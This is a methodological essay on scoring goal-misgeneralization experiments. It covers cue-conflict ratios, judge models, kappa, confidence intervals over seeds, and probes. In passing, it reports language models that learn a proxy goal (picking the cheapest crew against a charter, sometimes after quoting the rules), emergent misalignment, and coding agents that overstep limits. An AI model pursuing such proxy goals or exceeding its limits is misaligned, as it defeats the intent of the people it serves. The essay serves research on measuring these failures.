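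*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection that applies most directly to goal misgeneralization. A model that gives the shape answer for 8% of images and the texture answer for 2% has the same shape bias as one that gives them for 80% and 20%. A rising shape bias may therefore mean only that the model's sensitivity to texture has fallen faster than its sensitivity to shape.

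They also point out that the size of the "neither" category depends on which answers the experimenter allows. The networks choose among 1,000 categories, but the benchmark counts only 16 of its own. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and rabbits aren't on the list, the benchmark records "cat". For a group of CNNs, this restriction raises the average share of shape answers from 4% to 20% and of texture answers from 21% to 30%. Shape bias calculated from these averages rises from 16% to 40%, even though the images and networks are the same. Extending the time limit in a maze could have a similar effect.

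Kim and colleagues' alternative uses separate images for each cue, with 10 categories that people recognize by shape and 10 that they recognize by texture. They score a network by where it places the correct category in its full ranking, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. The average score for each cue is the network's sensitivity to that cue.

One of Kim and colleagues' tests closely resembles the comparison of methods A and B. They gradually damaged trained ResNets by storing them at lower and lower numerical precision, from 32 bits down to 2. As accuracy fell, the old benchmark showed a growing preference for shape. On the new one, sensitivity to both cues fell, and so did the preference for shape. Kim and colleagues changed the images as well as the formula, so the ratio may not be the only cause of the old result. The test is still a good example of damage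 that looks like a change in preference.

Their sensitivities don't replace a conflict test, though, because a network could recognize both cues perfectly when it sees them separately and still choose texture every time they disagree. Testing the cues in separate images serves the same purpose as a capability control in a maze experiment.

### When the ratio is the right choice

Dividing by decided episodes is useful because models and policies often differ in competence, and any rate over all episodes mixes that difference with preference. Suppose one policy is tested early in training and again at the end. The early version reaches the cheese in 20 of 1,000 episodes and the corner in 60, and the final version reaches them in 240 and 720. The proxy rate over all episodes rises from 6% to 72%, which could suggest that training created the preference for the corner. The proxy rate over decided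 episodes is 75% both times, because the policy already favoured the corner when it could barely navigate, and training made it better at getting there.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the shares of all images beside the ratio, which makes it possible to check when the ratio can be trusted. Three of their comparisons come out very differently:

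| Network and training | Shape bias | Shape label | Texture label | Either label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary | 29.8% | 17.5% | 41.2% | 58.7% |
| AlexNet, matching altered copies | 29.9% | 12.6% | 29.5% | 42.1% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50, predicting rotations | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary (second baseline) | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 60.1% |
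| ResNet-50, distorted training images | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 61.6% |

The AlexNet pair supports using the ratio. Training the network to match altered copies of the same image lowers the texture answers by almost 12 percentage points, but the shape answers fall in the same proportion, so the balance between the two doesn't change. Only the ratio makes this obvious, since the drop in texture answers might by itself look like a reduced texture bias.

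In the rotation pair, shape bias rises by about 10 points, although the network gives shape answers about as often as before. It mostly replaces texture answers with answers that match neither cue. Method B may show the same pattern, which would be weak support for a claim that the network had learned to use shape.

The last pair is the most convincing. Hermann and colleagues added colour distortion, blur and noise to the training images, cropped them less severely and trained for longer. Shape bias more than tripled, while the share of images given either the shape or the texture label barely changed, so shape answers must have replaced texture answers. An experimenter could look for the same pattern in the mazes by training method B's policies until they reach a goal in about 80% of episodes, as method A's do, and then comparing the ratios again.

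## Scoring experiments on language models

In a maze, a program can label an episode by checking which squares the mouse reached. A language model produces text or a sequence of tool calls, such as commands to edit a file or send an email, and its goals usually aren't locations that a program can check. A person or, often, a second language model called a judge has to read the output and decide which goal it served. The "neither" category also covers more kinds of behavior, because a language model can refuse the task or give an answer that makes no sense.

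### Two matched goals without a judge

The easiest way to avoid these problems is to design a task in which each goal requires a different short answer. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, did this in an invented world where a model assigns trading voyages to crews. One goal is to follow the Charter, whose rules cover the crews' skills, specialties and recent workload but not their cost. The other is to pick the cheapest crew.

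Researchers first trained separate copies of a model on documents about AI dispatchers who follow the Charter, documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, or unrelated text. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which both goals lead to the same choice of crew, and tested it on cases where the goals lead to different choices. The answers have a fixed format, so a program can classify each one as choosing the Charter's crew, the cheapest crew or another crew, or as unparseable.

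The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, with 3,000 decisions per row. The last column follows from the others. In the rows marked "2%", 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured one goal over the other.

| Documents | Fine-tuning examples | Charter | Cheapest | Other crew | Unparseable | Cheapest over decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | None | 16% | 7% | 20% | 57% | 30% |
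| Charter | None | 33% | 14% | 26% | 26% | 30% |
| Unrelated | Ambiguous | 37% | 55% | 7% | 2% | 60% |
| Charter | Ambiguous | 90% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 7% |
| Profit | Ambiguous | 5% | 92% | 2% | 1% | 95% |
| Charter | 2% favour cheapest | 13% | 82% | 4% | 1% | 86% |
| Profit | 2% favour Charter | 38% | 46% | 7% | 9% | 55% |
| Profit | 2% favour cheapest | 0% | 62% | 0% | 38% | 100% |

The three rows with ambiguous examples show that identical fine-tuning data can produce opposite preferences, depending on what the model learned earlier. Baines and colleagues also conclude that a 2% share of conflicting examples reverses either preference. This is clearly true of the model trained on Charter documents, but the model trained on profit documents still picks the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's crew.

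Without the "unparseable" column, two of the comparisons would be misleading. Before any fine-tuning, the Charter documents mainly made the model more likely to give a readable answer. The share of Charter choices doubled from 16% to 33%, but the share of cheapest choices doubled too, so the balance between the goals stayed the same. The model in the last row picked the cheapest crew every time its answer was readable, but because many of its answers were unparseable, that was only 62% of decisions, compared with 82% for the model trained on Charter documents. Someone would have to read a sample of the unparseable answers to find out whether they name a crew in the wrong format or are nonsense.

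The "other crew" column gives a rough estimate of how often a model picks a given crew by accident. If five crews bid and a confused model picks among them at random, it should pick the cheapest crew as often as it picks each of the three crews that neither goal favours. In the second row, those three crews get 26% of the choices between them, or about 9% each, so most of the 14% for the cheapest crew could be accidental. After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the same calculation gives an accidental rate of only about 1% for the Charter model.

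### Asking the model about its goal

Unlike a maze policy, a language model can answer questions about the intended goal. Baines and colleagues quizzed two versions of the Charter model on the rules and asked how they would choose a crew and whether they would put rules before profit. One version had seen only ambiguous examples in fine-tuning, and the other had seen the 2% of examples that favour the cheapest crew. Their answers were nearly identical, although one followed the Charter in 90% of test decisions and the other in 13%. A model's stated goals are therefore a poor substitute for scoring its decisions.

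The quiz is more useful as a capability control, since it shows that the second version still knew the rules. But a model that knows a rule in a quiz may not be able to apply it to a list of crews. A more direct control is to put the intended goal in the prompt. When Baines and colleagues did this with a smaller model, telling it to follow the Charter made little difference, but spelling out the rules increased Charter choices. Some failures may therefore come from not recalling the rules at the right moment. Models that reason before answering sometimes quoted the Charter and then picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

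They also varied how much more the Charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. The model with only ambiguous examples kept choosing the Charter's crew as the price rose, while the version with 2% conflicting examples chose it much less often. Price plays a similar role to distance in a maze, so measuring the rate at only one price could hide how strongly a model holds to the goal.

### Filtering by judged coherence

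Many behaviours don't fit a fixed answer format, so the experimenter needs a judge. One widely used scoring rule comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Only the scoring rule is relevant here, because these experiments don't compare two matched goals.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a scoring rule from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues. A judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude gibberish and refusals, which might also get low alignment scores.

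The result depends on what happens to the excluded answers. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, applies the rule to models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. It collects 150 answers to each of eight questions, or 1,200 per model, and counts only the coherent answers in the denominator.

| Fine-tuning data | Coherent | Misaligned | Over coherent answers | Over all answers |
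|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.88% | 4.5% |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% | 3.9% |

The gap between the models is 1.4 percentage points when incoherent answers are excluded from the denominator and 0.6 when they are included. More than half of the apparent difference comes from the first model's larger number of incoherent answers, 282 compared with 161. The headline rate doesn't show how many answers were excluded, so a reader needs the coherent count to work that out.

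The rule may also treat refusals inconsistently. In *Semantic Containment*, the judge's prompt describes a fully coherent answer as "clear, relevant, well-structured", so the judge might mark down a refusal as irrelevant. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* also discards answers that score below 50 for coherence, but its judge rates only whether the answer makes sense in context. A polite refusal would probably pass that test and stay in the denominator. In a goal misgeneralization experiment, it's better to give refusals their own label, because a refusal can be a competent choice rather than a capability failure like gibberish.

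*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds a third condition, that the answer must lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. A model trained on risky financial advice may recommend a gamble when someone asks how to make a quick buck, but that answer only repeats what the model learned. Such questions resemble non-distinguishing levels, because the model would answer the same way whether it had learned a narrow habit or something broader.

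### Giving the judge a "neither" option

A judge who can only choose between the intended and proxy goals must score every refusal and muddled answer as one or the other. Adding a "neither" option helps, but the wording matters. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) studies a benchmark in which models decide whether behaviour follows a social norm, breaks it, or falls outside it. When the models could see the norm, defining the "neither" answer raised the share of outside-the-norm cases they identified by 33 percentage points. But they still identified 66% of these cases with a control prompt that defined nothing, so part of the gain came from being allowed to answer "neither".

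Permission to answer "neither" can also make a judge overuse the label, so the experimenter should check how many clear cases of goal pursuit the judge now calls "neither". Mistakes are easier to trace if the judge answers two separate questions, first whether the answer competently pursues any listed goal, and then which one. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* found that models were much better at deciding whether behaviour followed a norm than at noticing that the norm didn't apply, and that a single three-way score hid this difference.

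### Checking the judge against people

The usual check is to have people label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's labels, then compare the two. Raw agreement is easy to misread. If 90 of 100 answers pursue the intended goal, a judge that writes "intended" every time agrees with people 90% of the time and detects nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

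where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. The judge in the example has $p_o = p_e = 0.9$, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human preferences between pairs of answers. On one benchmark, the highest kappa was only 0.51, from a judge with 84.9% raw agreement. The gap is due partly to chance agreement and partly to pairs that people called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out but kappa appears to include. Dropping the answers that people labelled "neither" would be the same mistake, since those are often the hardest to judge.

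When a label is rare, kappa can be near zero even if the judge and the human labellers agree on almost every answer. Suppose people find the proxy goal in 2 of 100 answers and the judge finds it in 2 different ones. They agree on 96 answers, but chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports values of −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare violations, and attributes most such scores to this effect. But a low kappa shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact, because the judge in this example missed both real cases and is useless for measuring the proxy rate. It's better to hand-label extra answers that are likely to show the rare label and report how many of the real cases the judge finds.

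People also disagree with each other, which limits how high kappa can be expected to go. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled 135 items. One judge's kappa with their combined labels was 0.77, and kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. This is reasonable evidence that the judge could replace an expert on that task. Agreement also depends on which labels the judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

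Sometimes more than one label is defensible, as when an answer follows the rules and also saves money. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines how forcing raters to choose a single label can affect the results when an LLM judge is validated. If raters can instead mark every label they would accept, experimenters can separate the judge's mistakes from answers that don't distinguish the goals.

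A judge model can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that one small judge, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated the test, yet it favoured one position in the prompt so strongly that answers placed there won about 69% of comparisons. A judge choosing between two goals may have the same bias, so the experimenter should swap the order in which the prompt lists the goals.

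### Correcting the judged rate

The hand-labelled sample can also correct the rate itself. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a judge's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, and its specificity, the share of other cases it correctly rejects. Suppose a judge labels 20% of answers "proxy", with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It wrongly labels 10% of the other answers "proxy", so the corrected rate is

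$$\frac{0.20-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=12.5\%.$$

This has the same form as the correction for coins that a policy collects by accident, with the judge's false alarms replacing the accidental successes.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against correcting several models' scores with one hand-labelled sample unless there is a justification for sharing it. Suppose two models never pursue the proxy, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of one model's answers and 15% of the other's. The models will appear to differ by 10 percentage points, and a shared correction won't remove the difference. This is a serious risk when comparing training methods, because a method that changes how a model writes may also change the judge's error rates, so each method needs its own hand-labelled sample.

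### Having a capability and using it

A judge can establish what an answer achieved, but not whether the model could have done better. The GD score of Everitt and colleagues, which divides a model's improvement over random performance by the improvement it could have achieved, is meant to separate the two. They estimate what a model could have achieved by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The calculation has three steps:

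1. Ask the model only to estimate one block's height, and record its errors over many attempts.
2. Simulate the full task by adding randomly chosen errors from step 1 to the true heights. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and average the true heights of the resulting towers.
3. Average the heights of towers built from random pairs.

Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 6 cm tall. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15.3 cm. If the simulated towers average 16.8 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.3 cm, its score is about 0.66. The score drops if the model measures less accurately in the full task than when measuring is its only task, but not if it measures equally badly in both.

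Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably measure again. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the achievable level.

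The score also differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement of blocks almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores. Longer conversations didn't fully explain such drops in performance, because Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same subtasks in one conversation.

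This approach assumes that the model can combine the subtasks and tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that the model didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but excluding them could make a weaker model that often gets stuck look more goal-directed.

The main limitation for goal misgeneralization is that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A low score could mean that the model is pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have rewarded short outputs and timely completion. An experimenter could compute the score for both candidate goals. In the shipping task, the experimenter would test separately whether the model can work out which crew the Charter requires and which crew is cheapest.

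### A language agent in a grid

Arghal and colleagues gave a language model a goal with a location, so they needed no judge. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, received a grid as text and chose one move at a time. They used five grid sizes and six obstacle densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs per grid. The goal success rate is the share of runs that end on the goal square. They also measured per-action agreement, which fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

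They tested for irrelevant influences by reflecting, rotating or transposing each grid, or swapping the start and the goal, all of which keep the shortest path the same length. Across 300 pairs of grids, neither the success rate nor per-action agreement changed significantly. This is evidence against some simple biases, but the test could miss a preference for one corner. If the original goals were placed randomly, such a preference would help in some grids and hurt in others both before and after a rotation, so the average would barely change.

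Three further environments added a key:

- **A key and a locked door:** The model needed the key to reach the goal. It succeeded in every run.
- **A useless key:** With the door removed, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs.
- **Two equally short paths:** With a useless key on one path, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

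The drop in success is about four runs in 100 and could easily be chance. The 67.3% is more striking, but Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model crossed the same square when the key was absent, which would show how often it crosses by accident. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Another possible cause is the prompt. Even in grids without a door, it includes an explanation of how keys open doors and the rule that the model must pick up the key before it can open one.

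### What probes add to behaviour

A model that moves away from the goal may have a different goal or may have misread the grid. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers used to recover information from a network's internal activations. Given the activations and a square's coordinates, a probe predicts whether the square contains a wall, open space, the model or the goal. The best type of probe was right about 70% of the time. Even in the largest grids, its estimates of the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average.

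Arghal and colleagues then computed the best moves on the map the probe had recovered. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on this map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a useful way to split the "neither" category, but the 57.9% should be compared with how often a wrong move would match an unrelated map by chance. That might be about half the time in an open grid, where two directions are often equally good, and about a quarter of the time in a maze. The observed figures were 88.4% in the sparsest grids with obstacles and 37.4% in the densest mazes, so the evidence is much weaker in mazes. The probe also makes mistakes. Moves that were wrong on the recovered map were usually right in the real grid, which suggests the model often had better information than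 the probe recovered.

Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves. The best one got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the model or the goal had moved, the chosen move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once could change it.

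These probes mainly help to separate misperception from other failures. They recover the location of the goal square, but not which object the model is trying to reach. A model that had learned to collect keys could have a perfect map of the grid, including the goal square, and still walk to the key. To identify the goal the model was pursuing, an experimenter would need to train a probe on cases where the model's target varies while the grid stays the same, then show that changing the activations the probe uses also changes the model's destination.

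## Reporting counts, uncertainty and unexplained behaviour

Some readers will disagree with the experimenter's scoring choices, whether a program, a person or a judge model assigns the labels. They can substitute their own choices only if the study publishes the counts behind its headline rate and the rules used to produce those counts.

### A format for recomputing the rate

A complete report needs a list of rules and a table of each seed's counts. The two tables below provide these for an invented experiment in which ten policies learned to reach cheese in the top-right corner of a maze and were then tested with cheese at random positions.

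| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policies | 10 trained, one per seed; all 10 reported |
| Test levels | The same 1,000 distinguishing levels for every policy, in a 13-by-13 grid with a clear path to the corner |
| Intended goal | Mouse steps onto the cheese's square, which ends the episode |
| Proxy goal | Mouse steps onto the corner square; the episode continues |
| Tie rule | First contact, with "both" counted separately |
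| Time limit | 128 steps |
| Exclusions | 75 of 1,075 generated levels, because walls seal off the cheese; no policies or episodes |
| Accidental success rate | Same policies and levels, with the cheese invisible |
| Capability control | 1,000 extra levels with the cheese in the corner |

| Seed | Cheese only | Corner only | Both, corner first | Stuck | Wandering | Accidental cheese | Control passed |
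|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 688 | 62 | 41 | 26 | 161 | 985 |
| 2 | 296 | 561 | 59 | 50 | 34 | 158 | 979 |
| 3 | 148 | 702 | 78 | 44 | 28 | 152 | 991 |
| 4 | 781 | 149 | 21 | 22 | 27 | 149 | 988 |
| 5 | 214 | 655 | 65 | 39 | 27 | 163 | 983 |
| 6 | 157 | 309 | 31 | 471 | 32 | 118 | 962 |
| 7 | 271 | 606 | 54 | 40 | 29 | 160 | 980 |
| 8 | 192 | 671 | 69 | 43 | 25 | 166 | 987 |
| 9 | 388 | 472 | 48 | 55 | 37 | 155 | 974 |
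| 10 | 223 | 641 | 59 | 46 | 31 | 157 | 982 |
| Total | 2,853 | 5,454 | 546 | 851 | 296 | 1,539 | 9,811 |

Scored by first contact, the policies went to the corner in 6,000 of 10,000 episodes, or 60.0%. That rate becomes 54.5% if "both" episodes count toward the intended goal, 67.8% if the stuck and wandering episodes are left out, and 71.5% if every episode except "cheese only" counts as going to the corner.

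The accidental column provides the data for the chance-contact correction. If a competent cheese-seeker always succeeds, the policies sought the cheese in (28.5 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4) = 15.5% of episodes overall. The same calculation gives 74% for seed 4 and a slightly negative value for seed 3.

Readers also need the log of when each event happened so they can recompute the labels under a shorter time limit. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show why the limit matters. They ran one algorithm on a simple driving task with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and the shorter limits made its average performance look better and its runs look more alike.

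They also advise caution about dropping runs that performed badly. Animal researchers sometimes exclude animals that perform poorly because they know of genes that impair particular tasks, but reinforcement learning researchers have no equivalent knowledge. Excluding seed 6 because it often got stuck would hide one of the more interesting results.

An experiment with a judge model needs two more entries: the judge's prompt and its error counts on the hand-labelled sample.

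### Seeds, levels and episodes

The 60% estimates how often policies from this training method go to the corner first. The ten policies are the independent evidence for this estimate, because the 1,000 episodes in each row of the table share the quirks of one network. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise averages returns within each training run and treats the runs, not the episodes, as the independent units.

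The ten corner-first shares range from 17% to 78%, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of their mean is 0.20/√10, or about 0.063. Treating all 10,000 episodes as independent gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10,000), or about 0.005, which is 13 times too small.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" and gives the usual interval as the mean plus or minus t standard errors. For a 95% interval with ten seeds, t is 2.262, so the interval runs from 46% to 74%, compared with 59% to 61% from the mistaken calculation.

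Running more episodes per seed would barely reduce the standard error of the overall rate. *WATERFALL* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, notes that 1,000 episodes already give a policy's success rate a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all the spread in the table therefore comes from real differences between policies. Using only 100 episodes per seed would raise the standard error of the overall rate from 0.063 to just 0.065, while doubling the number of seeds would reduce it to about 0.045.

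*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each baseline method with 20 seeds on eight tasks to measure how much extra seeds help. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and narrowed slowly after that. On two tasks, though, it was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to agree. Even ten seeds can miss serious failures. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5% of runs fail badly, so there is a 60% chance that none of ten runs will.

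*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which changing only the seed made comparisons between algorithms unreliable. It also describes a 2021 proposal to average only the middle half of runs. This reduces the influence of outliers, but here it would discard seeds 4 and 6, whose policies behave least like the others.

**Resampling.** The t interval assumes that results across seeds roughly follow a bell curve. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by drawing new samples from the observed data:

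1. Draw ten seeds at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 1,000 levels with replacement.
3. Compute the rate from the episodes that match the drawn seeds and levels.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rates.

If all policies run on the same levels, one draw of levels should apply to every drawn seed, as in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026). If each policy has its own levels, step 2 has to draw levels separately within each drawn seed, as in *How Much, Then Where* (2026). For the invented experiment, the resulting interval is about 47% to 71%.

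Skipping step 1 can produce a false finding. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long-running records of people and households, one difference had an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075 when the researchers averaged over five seeds first. When they resampled the seeds too, the interval was −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and they reported no effect.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. With ten seeds, it seems safer to report the t interval and every seed's result.

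An interval for the mean also doesn't describe how much individual policies differ. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two algorithms 100 times each on 59 tasks, and only about 32% of the results were compatible with a bell curve. On one task, 30% of the runs failed, yet the range within one standard deviation of the mean excluded them. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With ten seeds, this range is close to the full range, which the table already shows.

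Published work on goal misgeneralization often gives less detail. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot the mean over seeds with a band of one standard error, which is roughly a 65% confidence interval for eight seeds. Their map of how one maze policy handles different cheese positions uses only the first of eight seeds.

### Intervals for a single policy

Episodes are the right unit when the question is about one particular policy. For a share $\hat p$ of n episodes, the Wilson interval is

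$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Langosco and colleagues' figure of 89% for the yellow gem, from 102 episodes, gives roughly 81% to 94%.

The simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 83% to 95%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 data points, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives an interval of zero width when every episode has the same outcome. The Wilson interval has a nonzero width in that case, and is 97% to 100% for the CoinRun policy that continued past the permeable wall in all 114 cases.

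The range of 81% to 94% covers only variation between episodes of the tested policy. It doesn't account for differences between seeds, lines the policy couldn't see or the choice of which episodes to exclude. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several seeds in each experiment, but they don't break the 89% down by seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found opposite preferences in policies that differed only in their seeds. Brown and Young argue that similarities among their many training pipelines partly make up for using only one seed per pipeline. That is reasonable for average trends but not for claims about a single pipeline.

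The Wilson interval also works with seeds as the unit, if each seed has a yes-or-no result. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses it this way, and success in all 50 of its seeds gives an interval of 92.9% to 100%. In the invented experiment, eight of ten policies went to the corner first in most levels, so the interval is 49% to 94%.

### Three shares at once

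If an experimenter computes separate 95% intervals for "intended", "proxy" and "neither", the chance that at least one misses the true share can be as high as 15%. Goodman's method, available in statsmodels' *multinomial_proportions_confint*, a function in a Python statistics library, widens the intervals so that all three hold together about 95% of the time. With three categories, this amounts to using 2.39 instead of 1.96 in the Wilson formula. Here are both versions for one policy and 100 episodes:

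| Outcome | Episodes | Separate interval | Joint interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 25 | 17.5–34.3% | 16.2–36.5% |
| Proxy | 60 | 50.2–69.1% | 48.0–70.9% |
| Neither | 15 | 9.3–23.3% | 8.4–25.4% |

The separate interval implies that the policy pursues the proxy more than half the time, while the joint interval leaves this slightly uncertain. The separate interval is fine if the experimenter decided in advance to test only the proxy share. Otherwise, the joint interval is better.

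Goodman's method needs at least five episodes in every category. The function's other method, Sison-Glaz, needs about seven categories, so it doesn't suit a three-way result. For rare outcomes, the experimenter can adapt a Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues. The experimenter adds 1 to each count, uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and draws many sets of shares that each sum to one. The draws give an interval for any rate. For example, the proxy's share of decided episodes is 60/85 = 71%, with an interval of about 60% to 79%.

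All of these methods assume independent episodes, so they don't apply to the 10,000 episodes pooled from ten seeds. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed multinomial data with application to historical controls* (Budig, Schaarschmidt and Menssen, 2026) addresses a similar problem in toxicology, where animals within one study resemble each other more than animals from different studies. It multiplies the usual variance by a dispersion factor. For the corner-first share in the invented experiment, this factor is nearly 170, so the 10,000 episodes estimate the share about as precisely as 60 independent ones would.

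The experimenter can get joint intervals across seeds by computing all three shares in each bootstrap round and taking the 0.83rd and 99.17th percentiles of each share. The corresponding t interval for "neither" runs from −1% to 24%. It includes impossible negative values because seed 6 alone accounts for 44% of the "neither" episodes.

### Behaviour that fits no listed goal

Seed 6's policy got stuck in 471 test episodes but reached the cheese in 962 of the 1,000 control levels. This suggests it can still navigate, so its stuck episodes are worth examining.

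The first step is to publish example trajectories. Langosco and colleagues posted videos from all their environments, but readers can't tell from selected videos how common a behaviour is. It's better to draw a few episodes at random from every label and seed. *WATERFALL* uses recordings from the seed with the median return, which avoids showing only the best run. In this experiment, though, showing any single seed would hide how differently seeds 4 and 6 behave.

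The experimenter should describe the behaviour before naming a goal. For example, a report might state that the mouse spent the last 32 steps in the bottom-right corner in 438 of the 471 episodes, which anyone can check against the recordings. "The mouse seeks the bottom-right corner" is an interpretation, and a fixed rule such as "move right or down whenever possible" might produce the same episodes.

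Ramanauskas and Şimşek set a good example with an appendix that lists unusual policies by seed number and describes what each one did. One policy slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan. These preferences were all close to 50%, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek say the cycle is almost surely a statistical artefact.

A report should label a goal "exploratory" if the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. With ten policies and more than 100 squares, some square may look like a favourite destination by chance, and the episodes that suggested a goal can't also be an independent test of it.

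The test needs new levels and a prediction written in advance. For seed 6, the experimenter could build 200 levels in which the only route to the bottom-right corner starts with several steps to the left. A mouse that seeks the corner should take the detour, while one that follows the fixed rule should get stuck elsewhere. If the mouse reaches the corner in 171 of the 200 levels, or 86% (interval 80% to 90%), the goal of reaching the corner is a good explanation of this policy's behaviour.

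The main table should still list the 438 episodes as "stuck", with a note giving the new label. Counting them as pursuit of an unintended goal would raise the headline rate from 60.0% to 64.4%, and the report should give both figures. The fresh levels provide no evidence about how often training produces such a policy. One of the ten seeds produced one, which gives an interval of 2% to 40%, and only more seeds can narrow it.

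### Plotting preference against capability

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's scatter plots of preference against mean episode length make it easy to see whether policies with different preferences have kept their skills. But they don't show how often a policy reached neither object, and they place every policy with a mean of 100 steps or more on the border.

A three-way plot places each policy inside a triangle whose corners represent 100% intended, 100% proxy and 100% neither. A policy's position shows all three shares.

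Seeds 2 and 6 have the same height on the first kind of plot because both go to the corner first in about 68% of the episodes where they reach a goal. If successful trips take 14 steps and the other episodes count as 128, their means are about 24 and 71 steps. However, a policy that reached a goal in every level but always took 71 steps could land on the same spot as seed 6. In the triangle, seed 6 is halfway to the "neither" vertex, while the slow policy is on the opposite edge.

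The triangle can't separate fast policies from slow ones, or even from random ones in a small maze. Colouring each point by the median number of steps to first contact would show the difference. With only ten policies, a stacked bar for each seed is easier to read than a triangle.
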